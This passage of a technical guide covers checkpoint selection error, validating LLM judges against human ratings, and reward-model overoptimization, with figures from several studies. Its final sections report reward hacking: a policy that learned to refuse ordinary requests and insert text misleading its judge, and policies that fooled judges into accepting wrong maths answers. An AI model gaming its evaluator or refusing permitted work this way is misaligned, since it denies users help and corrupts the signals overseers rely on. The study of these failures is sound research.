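where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two checkpoints' scores, ρ is the correlation between them and n is the number of prompts. With both standard deviations at 1, a correlation of 0.8 and 584 prompts, the standard error is 0.026. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give 0.059. Neighbouring checkpoints write similar responses, so their scores tend to be strongly correlated, and pairing helps most where the differences are smallest.

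### Selection error

None of these controls removes the error that comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Imagine ten checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the reference, so each has a true win rate of 50%. The team compares each with the reference on 584 prompts, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Some will look better than 50% and some worse, and the team picks the best. For ten independent, normally distributed errors, the largest is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero:

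1.54 × 2.07 ≈ 3.2 points

The winner is therefore expected to show a win rate of about 53%, although it is no better than the reference. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will pass a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, because the 5% error rate applies only to a checkpoint the team chose before seeing its score.

The errors in a real comparison are not fully independent. All ten checkpoints answer the same prompts and are compared with the same reference responses, so unusually weak reference responses would raise all ten win rates together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) separates this shared error from each candidate's individual error. Only the individual error inflates the winner's expected score, because the shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. In the paper's experiments, small language models rewrote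 their own instructions and kept the rewrite that scored best, and individual error made up roughly 44% to 60% of the variance. With the same proportions, the expected inflation in the example would be 2.1 to 2.5 points.

Picking the best score still helps when the checkpoints really differ, but often less than it seems. Hu and Tang's model multiplies the winner's measured lead over the group average by

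s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true differences and e that of the individual errors. Suppose the ten checkpoints' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and each measurement has an independent error of 2.07 points. The multiplier is then 0.19. The winner's measured lead would average 3.5 points, of which only 0.7 would be real.

A team can fix this by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its win rate on another. If the team in the example runs its winner and the reference on 584 new prompts, the expected win rate is 50% again, because errors on those prompts didn't influence the choice. The result still has a standard error of 2.1 points. The new prompts also stop giving an unbiased measurement once the team uses the results to choose a checkpoint. For example, if the winner does badly and the team tries the runner-up on the same prompts,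 it has started selecting on those prompts too.

Reusing the same prompts from week to week increases this error over time, even if none of them enter the training data. In Hu and Tang's experiments, candidates competed on the same items for up to 20 generations. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 unseen items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but that was still about as large as a typical gain. Measuring an improvement of a few points would have taken a few hundred items.

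Hu and Tang compared strict tests for accepting a new version with a rule that keeps whichever version scores higher. On a question-classification task, a standard significance test produced 7 to 12 points less real improvement than the simple rule, and none of their stricter rules did reliably better than it over a whole run. Their tasks had right and wrong answers and their candidates were instructions, so the figures may not carry over to RLHF checkpoints. But the results support using a loose standard to carry a checkpoint into the next round, and running a fresh test before reporting how much the model has improved.

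### Agaram 2.5B

Kumaresan and colleagues developed Agaram 2.5B, released in October 2026, with an automatic judge and very little human rating. They trained it on example conversations, without RLHF, but they still had to choose among many checkpoints, as developers using RLHF do. The team had only three people, who could not read hundreds of replies for each checkpoint.

An LLM judge, Kimi K3, therefore did most of the grading. It marked a reply usable if it was correct, complete and in the right script, and stopped on its own. When the team first set up the judge, two passes over the same replies agreed on 88–90% of items. After total scores from later passes differed by up to 11 points, the team reported averages over several passes and treated gaps of a few points on 100 prompts as unresolved.

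For the final training run, the team wrote its selection rule in advance. A checkpoint had to translate about as well as the model from an earlier public preview, call tools at least as accurately, and pass short tests on its identity and on messages from users in crisis. Among those that qualified, the team would choose the earliest within 2 points of the best chat score. For each checkpoint, the table shows how many of 100 chat prompts received a usable reply, averaged over three passes, and which short tests the checkpoint failed.

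| Training step | Usable replies | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity and crisis |
| 300 | 38.7 | Identity and crisis |
| 400 | 40.7 | Identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | Identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity |
| 700 | 46.0 | One identity question |
| 800 | 42.0 | One identity question |
| 900 | 45.3 | One identity question |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | One identity question |
| 1,029 | 42.7 | One identity question |

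Step 200 had the best score but failed both the identity and crisis tests. No checkpoint qualified. From step 700 onwards, the only failure was on one identity question, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma. The team waived that question and chose step 700. Its lead over the later checkpoints was at most 4 points, which would count as unresolved under the team's own standard, so the table gives little reason to think step 700 was better than step 900 or 1,000.

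The next, stricter test used 100 prompts written by the first author, a native Tamil speaker, which no model saw until the team had fixed its choice. The plan was for 200, but he ran out of time. The judge compared step 700 with two earlier models, in both orders. Before generating any of these replies, the team had set a rule that step 700 needed a net preference of at least +10 points over each model, with a 95% interval entirely above zero.

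Step 700 scored +30 against the preview model, with an interval from +14.5 to +45.0. It did better on 52 prompts, worse on 23 and the same on 25. It scored only +3 against the other model, an unreleased one that was good at chat but poor at translation, with an interval from −12.5 to +18.5. The rule required a checkpoint to pass both comparisons, so step 700 failed.

The first author released it anyway. The rule limited the team's claim to a preference over the preview model, but it did not decide the release. The team discloses this, along with the waiver and the missing prompts. The +10 threshold made little difference because, with 100 prompts, a result had to reach about +17 before its interval excluded zero.

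Even the successful comparison supports only a limited conclusion. On the 50 everyday prompts, the judge rated 25 of step 700's replies usable, compared with 24 of the preview model's. Most of the problems it flagged in step 700's replies were factual errors. Kumaresan and colleagues suggest that step 700 had improved more in tone, language and following requests than in knowledge, which would explain why a pairwise judge preferred it but a rubric grader scored the two models almost the same.

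The only human rating of replies came much earlier and covered 30 prompts. The first author compared two checkpoints without knowing which was which and preferred the later one by 17 to 8, with five ties. The automatic judge had scored the earlier checkpoint higher, rating 52 of its 100 replies usable, compared with 45 for the later one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the team continued from the checkpoint he preferred. No human study of the released model had taken place when the team published its report, which lists a study by native speakers among the next steps.

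## Testing the judge against human ratings

The Agaram team's judge and the first author favoured different checkpoints, and 30 human-rated prompts were too few to show which was right. A larger comparison would have shown how far to trust the judge, but only for decisions like those in the comparison.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is item agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. For a choice between two responses, guessing gives 50%. For pass-or-fail marks, a judge with no skill can score much higher. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations, physicians mark whether a response meets written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 77% of the physicians' marks were "met", so a grader that marked everything "met" without reading it would agree with 77%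 of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned marks at random but used each mark as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly. For the grader that always marks "met", P_o and P_e are both 0.77, so kappa is 0. If another grader also marks 77% of criteria as met but agrees with physicians 85% of the time, P_e is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, and kappa is 0.58.

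Medical studies often report macro F1 instead. For each mark, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct uses of the mark, FP wrong uses and FN missed ones. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader that always marks "met" gets 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44.

The third measure compares rankings of whole models. The team ranks several models by average judge score, ranks them again by human preference, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other.

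The fourth measure is how often the judge picks the better of two checkpoints that are close in quality. A team makes this decision every week, but testing the judge on it requires knowing which checkpoint people prefer, and finding that out can take thousands of ratings.

The invented win rates below, all against the same reference model, show how a judge can do well on the third measure but fail the fourth.

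| Model | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 12% | 9% |
| Older model 2 | 21% | 17% |
| Older model 3 | 30% | 33% |
| Older model 4 | 38% | 36% |
| Older model 5 | 45% | 47% |
| Checkpoint A | 53% | 58% |
| Checkpoint B | 54% | 56% |
| Checkpoint C | 55% | 54% |

The two columns have a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Pearson correlation of 0.99. But the judge ranks the three checkpoints in the reverse of the human order, so the team would carry forward the worst one.

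Item agreement may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a judge agrees with people 65% of the time, whichever response they prefer. If people prefer a new checkpoint to the old one on 55% of prompts, the judge will pick it on

0.65 × 55% + 0.35 × 45% = 51.5%

The better checkpoint still wins on average with the judge, but its lead shrinks from 5 points with human ratings to 1.5. Because the lead is smaller, the team needs about 4,400 prompts with the judge for it to reach two standard errors, compared with about 400 with human ratings.

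Now suppose the judge leans towards long answers. It agrees with people 70% of the time when they prefer the wordier checkpoint and 60% when they prefer the other. If people prefer the wordier one on only 45% of prompts, the judge will pick it on

0.70 × 45% + 0.40 × 55% = 53.5%

Overall agreement is 64.5%, almost the same as before, but the judge now picks the wrong checkpoint. Adding prompts would only make the team more confident in the mistake. The same judge would still correctly rank models that are far apart in quality. For example, if people preferred the wordier model on 20% of prompts, the judge would pick it on 46%, still less than half.

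### Reward-model benchmarks and the results of training

Frick and colleagues tested which measures predict how useful a reward model is in training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between responses from two unnamed models. The most accurate judge, an ensemble of LLMs, agreed with 68.6% of people's choices, excluding ties. Yet its ranking of the 20 models in the data had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the human ranking.

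They then used nine leading reward models to select training data for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained a separate copy on each selection with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reinforcement learning loop. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models and three unaltered models. The best of the nine would be expected to beat the original Llama in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

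Item agreement predicted these results best, while rank correlation barely predicted them. This makes sense because each reward model had to choose among 16 responses from a single model, and telling 20 models apart helps little with that. Accuracy on a reward model's weaker categories of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

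With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the best of many candidate measures will tend to look better than it is. The experiment also used only one base model and did not use PPO.

Among these top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated with worse results after training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The six domains are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally correct answers. The top reward model in the paper averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions.

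Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from other tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The scores predicted the results of PPO training less well, which the team tested with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. When a reward model came from a different base model than the policy, the policy often did much worse, even if the reward model had a top score.

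A strong overall correlation can also hide mistakes about which models are best. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models into reward models in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. Scores on several ordinary benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the reward models' quality, but the top models on those benchmarks overlapped relatively little with the top reward models.

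Public benchmarks are useful for ruling out weak judges, but the two responses in most of their pairs differ more than responses from neighbouring checkpoints do. Part of Preference Proxy Evaluations comes closer because it pairs a correct response with a wrong one from the same model. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested in 2024 picked the correct response 69% of the time, and only 59% on difficult science questions. Newer judges probably do better, but a team still needs to test its own judge on its own checkpoints.

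### Correlation, repeatability and actual agreement

A judge's marks can correlate highly with people's marks and still be consistently different from them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers to factual and technical questions. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judges did the same.

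Thirty-six of the judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average mark. Han and colleagues then calculated each judge's kappa with the annotators and compared it with the annotators' kappa with one another, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 judges passed this second test. Of these, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were more than one standard deviation above it.

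How many fail depends heavily on the cutoff. At 1.96 standard deviations, a common statistical threshold, 33 of the 36 would have passed. Agreement was also easier than it would be in open-ended chat, because everyone had a reference answer.

A low kappa does not always matter. A judge that scores every answer 0.3 points below the human rating has a low kappa but ranks checkpoints correctly, because every checkpoint loses the same amount. The deduction would cause trouble if the team required a minimum average score for release. Plotting judge scores against human ratings, as Meta did for Llama 2, would reveal it.

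A judge that scores consistently may still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses three times each on a 100-point scale. LLaMA gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, and were on average 23.0 and 9.5 points too high. The raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings doesn't explain the gap. Both judges were weak by current standards, and the responses came from GPT-2, so these results are weak evidence about stronger judges.

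### Close responses and unfamiliar subjects

A judge's scores can correlate with human ratings partly because they reflect which prompts are hard. If every model answers one prompt badly and another well, a judge that scores the first prompt's answers low and the second's high will agree with people about both prompts, even if its scores don't show which model did better on either.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg separated how well GPT-5's scores matched reference scores overall from how well they distinguished between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the dataset. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. Choosing GPT-5's top-scoring response achieved only 21.0% of the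 improvement over random choice that always choosing the best response would have achieved. One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on its 100-point scale and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs.

Adding a deliberately bad response to each set raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four responses apart. A team that includes obviously bad responses in its validation set can inflate its results in the same way.

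GPT-5 chose between two responses better when it compared them directly than when it scored each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores were tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 66% of the time for the smallest reference-score differences and 94% for the largest. But in a stricter test with four responses and a limited token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

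A correlation of 0.27 is less of a problem when comparing checkpoints, because averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the random error. It is still more relevant than 0.47 because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, and recognising the hard ones doesn't help to choose between them.

*MedPsy* (2026), which describes a family of small medical models, gives an example of close models changing order when the grader changes. Three LLM graders scored the models on HealthBench and ranked the released ones in the same order, but one grader reversed two close variants of Qwen3-4B that the team was considering as a starting point. Human ratings of the two variants would be needed to tell which order was right.

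A judge may also work well on one subject and poorly on another. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges could tell whether answers were supported by the documents given to the model. It used 100 answers from each of 12 datasets and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one (0.5 for guessing).

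GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.783 overall, but its scores ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on questions written by experts. With 100 answers per dataset, chance explains some of this spread but probably not all of it. A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored only 0.603 overall, although every verdict was in the right format and came with a plausible explanation. The reference labels came from LLM annotators calibrated against people, so these scores measure agreement with human judgment only indirectly.

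### What human disagreement implies

People often disagree about which response is better, so no judge can match every rater. But a judge can agree with raters more often than two raters agree with each other, which for OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers was 73% of the time.

Suppose every comparison is equally hard, and each labeler independently picks the response most people would prefer with probability q. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so an agreement rate of 73% gives q = 0.84. A judge that always picked the response most people would prefer would agree with a single labeler 84% of the time and with the majority vote of three labelers about 93% of the time.

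At the other extreme, suppose people agree completely on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest. Two labelers would again agree 73% of the time, but so would the best possible judge and a labeler, because any choice on an evenly split comparison matches only half of people. The highest possible agreement between a judge and one labeler is therefore between 73% and 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across comparisons.

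Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians in the HealthBench data. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly when a response was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the most unusual physicians' marks hardly changed the disagreement rate. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but explained only about 3% of the variation. Clearer prompts should therefore reduce disagreement a little, but much of it would probably remain.

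Automatic graders come close to physicians on this task. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, found a small gap on 52 cases from the original data, where its English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 for agreement between physicians. In the Japanese data, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of only 0.51.

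A judge that agrees with human raters as often as they agree with each other can still be less useful than a panel of raters. When a team averages ratings from different people, their mistakes partly cancel. A single judge applies the same bias to every response, so a judge and a person who each agree with other raters 73% of the time can lead to different conclusions about which checkpoint is better.

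### Measuring a judge's biases

To measure length bias, a team can split human-rated pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, then compare the judge's agreement with people in each group. In the earlier example, the rates were 70% and 60%, a gap large enough to reverse the choice of checkpoint.

Length is a poor guide to correctness. A baseline that Frick and colleagues included, which judged responses only by length, picked the correct answer in 46% of pairs overall and only 31% on programming tasks, so a judge with a strong preference for long answers would do badly there. Correcting for length can also introduce mistakes. When Landesberg used response length to recalibrate five judges, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by 38% on average, but their agreement about which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 percentage points.

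The team can measure position bias without human ratings by showing the judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order. Suppose that in 200 pairs the judge picks the same response both times in 150, whichever comes first in 40, and whichever comes second in 10. It has then picked the response shown first in 230 of 400 judgments, or 57.5%. If one checkpoint's responses always came first, it would appear to win 57.5% of comparisons with an equally good rival. Averaging the two orders, as Han and colleagues and the Agaram team did, cancels this advantage, but the 50 pairs where the verdict depended on order then give no information about which response is better.

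Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own family of models. To measure it, the team needs human ratings of the same pairs, because a high win rate for that family may only mean that its responses are better. If people prefer the family's responses 50% of the time and the judge picks them 56% of the time, the judge favours them by six percentage points. When the main grader and the model being tested come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second grader. Self-preference should matter less for two checkpoints from one training run, since it probably affects both about equally. It matters more in comparisons with a competitor's model, or when only one checkpoint has learned from the judge's responses.

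These biases depend on the judge, its prompt and the task, so a figure from another project is a poor substitute for measuring them on the team's own responses.

### A validation protocol

The main validation set should contain pairs of responses from neighbouring checkpoints to prompts chosen at random from the kinds users send. The team should add other sets for important subjects and languages, safety requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. It should report results on these sets separately, because adding extra difficult prompts to the main set would distort the average.

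Two people should rate each pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. The original ratings are worth keeping because they show how much people agree and can help correct the judge's estimate of a win rate.

Zeloni and colleagues require at least 30 cases for a rough check and at least 100 before a judge can influence decisions. They deliberately include borderline cases and, for pass-or-fail marks, make sure the rarer mark makes up at least 30% of the set. One hundred pairs are enough to expose a very poor judge, but at 70% agreement, the margin of error is still about nine points either way. With 400 pairs, it falls to about 4.5 points. Detecting a ten-point length bias also takes roughly 400 pairs if people prefer the longer response in half of them.

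A team with five special categories could reasonably have people rate 400 random pairs and 100 pairs from each category. Rating each of the 900 pairs twice, at three minutes per rating, takes 90 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. The category results will reveal only large problems.

The team should decide in advance what counts as a pass. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) bases its rule on human performance. Three senior physicians marked responses to 159 items, and their majority vote served as the reference. The automatic grader passed if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too generous because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes passing easier. Zeloni and colleagues avoid this by requiring the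 interval to be narrow enough and its lower end to exceed a minimum.

A judge that agrees with people on individual pairs may still choose the wrong checkpoint, so whenever people compare two whole checkpoints, the team should record whether the judge picked the same winner. This evidence builds up slowly. If the judge agrees with people in 9 of 12 comparisons, the 95% interval for its agreement rate runs from about 43% to 95%.

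The validation applies only to the judge and the kind of responses the team tested. The table lists suggested checks to repeat when either changes.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New judge model or version | The full validation |
| New judge prompt or scoring criteria | The full validation |
| New subject or language | At least 100 pairs from that category |
| New training round | About 100 pairs from the latest checkpoints, and the full validation if agreement falls clearly |

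The team should test the judge against human ratings again whenever it changes the prompt or the model. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 chat models as judges with five types of prompt, dropping the weaker combinations as they went. The best prompt depended heavily on the model. Providers can also update a hosted model without notice, so the team should regularly rerun a small set of saved responses and check whether the verdicts have changed.

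A judge that agreed with human raters on an earlier policy's outputs may not agree with them on a stronger policy's, even if the judge stays the same. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, word overlap agreed modestly with labelers at first but stopped doing so once the models improved. Teams that collect new preferences in every round can keep some for validation, as Meta did for Llama 2, but must not train the reward model on them.

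If the judge's agreement with the human raters falls, the team should check whether the raters also agree less with each other. If they do, the responses may have become harder to tell apart, and the team will need more prompts to choose between checkpoints. If the raters still agree as often, the judge is the more likely problem, and the team should retrain or replace it before selecting the next checkpoint.

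## What goes wrong when the judge is also the training target

Training a model to raise a judge's score reinforces the responses the judge wrongly favors along with those it rightly favors, so a fall in the judge's agreement with human raters is a predictable result.

### Noise first, then unfamiliar outputs

Suppose a reward model's score for a response equals the response's true quality plus a random error. The top-scoring responses will then be better than average, but their errors will also be higher than average. The same selection error inflates the score of the best of several checkpoints, but training selects among many thousands of sampled responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the same correction applies: the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the scores' variance that comes from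 true quality. If the errors have half the variance of true quality, that share is 2/3, so a 3-point rise in a policy's score corresponds to an expected 2-point gain in quality.

Noise of this kind inflates the score without making the policy worse, since expected quality still rises whenever the score does. A decline in quality must have another cause. The reward model learned from comparisons between an earlier policy's responses, where the longer answer may nearly always have been better. The model can then learn to reward length, because nothing in its data shows where extra length stops helping. Training pushes the policy past that point, and the score keeps rising while quality falls. Gao and colleagues mention seeing this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

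### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Tracking this decline with human raters would take many ratings at many points in training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team used 90% of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The gold model could score as many responses as they liked, so they could track both the gold and proxy scores throughout.

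"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to a prompt and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. For both, it measures how far the outputs moved from the starting policy's as d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

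With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β describes how quickly the gains turn into losses. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy's size and training data. The table shows the reinforcement learning curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5.

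| d | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gold score peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero. This gives log d = α/β − 1 = 1, so d is about 2.72. The gold score returns to zero, its level before training, when log d = α/β = 2, or d is about 7.39, although the proxy score has risen throughout.

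Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

With larger proxies, β was smaller, so the gold score peaked higher and declined later. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This is weak evidence that stronger policies do not overoptimize sooner, because only two policy sizes were compared.

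These curves show how a proxy reward model diverges from a second, "gold" reward model, not from human judgment. If human raters prefer answers that look right but aren't, the gold model learns that preference and the experiment can't detect the harm. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their policies were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that were.

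### Stopping early

On the illustrative curve, stopping too early lowers the gold score only slightly. A run that ends at d = 2 reaches 96% of the best gold score with about half the KL of the peak. A run that continues to d = 4 has more than twice the KL of the peak, and its gold score falls back to 90% of the best.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength, though they caution that other training settings might change this. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL distance without raising the gold score. When a team uses a KL penalty, a higher proxy score at the same distance therefore does not necessarily mean a better policy.

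In practice nobody sees the gold curve, so the stopping point has to come from somewhere else. Human ratings of several checkpoints from an earlier run can supply it. Theory can help too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the KL budget should grow with the number of preference comparisons. In their simplified model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

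σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the spread of true quality among responses. The fraction p stands for how far comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. While K is the smaller of the two terms, a larger budget can raise the limit. Beyond that, further optimization has no more information to draw on, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

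Extra data helps little because of the logarithm. When p is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 10%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score under best-of-n fit √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, and the two could be told apart only with the larger proxies.

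The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of saved responses, with no reinforcement learning and no human labels. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in score, so a KL budget worked out for best-of-n shouldn't be used for a PPO run. Still, the experiments suggest that a team that doubles its preference data should raise its KL limit only slightly.

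### Retraining on fresh preferences

Instead of stopping, a team can begin another round with a freshly trained reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose the team covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model for every round. If each round follows the same curve, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

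Training against a single reward model would have given a gold score of d(α − β log d), so using k fresh reward models adds βd log k. In the example, training to d = 7.39 against one reward model left the gold score at zero. With two reward models the score would be 2.56, and with four it would be 5.12.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, but they may change because responses become harder to tell apart as the policy improves. Annotators for Llama 2 increasingly saw little difference between the two responses, and a reward model trained on such comparisons could be worse than the previous one. The derivation also assumes that distances add up across rounds. Within a single run, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew linearly, but a new reward model may push the policy in a different direction. Gao and colleagues tested neither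 assumption. The formula also implies unlimited improvement if a team retrains often enough, so it must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen when the rounds become too short.

The result is more useful as an argument for using several rounds than as a forecast of their gains. The log k term multiplies only β, which mostly reflects the damage from unfamiliar outputs, so new reward models don't prevent selection for noise, which lowers α and starts again with each one. Retraining doesn't correct the raters either, so if they favour a confident tone over a correct answer, each new reward model will learn the same preference.

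### LLM judges as training targets

Gao and colleagues studied reward models that output a single number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated that study's design with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

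Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Policies trained against these judges reached or approached the maximum score, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty and grading criteria that the gold judge had written for each prompt also failed to prevent it.

The result was different for judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The gold judge's scores for the policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against this did not stop it. The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard.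 On the creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge that led to these outputs scored 85.9 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement. The same model trained without the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.1, and policies trained against it showed the familiar pattern of rising scores from the training judge and falling scores from the gold judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8 and failed the same way.

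Questions with known answers give firmer evidence, because measuring the damage doesn't require another judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training it to prefer the answers it had accepted raised the acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

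Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose, by making the model answer without its usual reasoning steps. With normal reasoning it got 84% right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. The difference follows from a simple identity:

gap = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers accepted − a × share of right answers rejected

where a is the policy's accuracy. If a judge accepts every right answer and 90% of wrong ones, the gap is 72 points at an accuracy of 20% but only 13.5 points at 85%. A team looking for this problem should therefore look first at prompts the policy finds hard.

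*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by Wang (2026) measured how soon the problem appears. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies on the same kind of maths problems, against judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that did not see the correct answers. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 test problems. The "fooled share" is how far the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers in training has moved from its starting level towards 100%.

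| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after 150 steps | Correct answers, before and after | Steps until the fooled share reached 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
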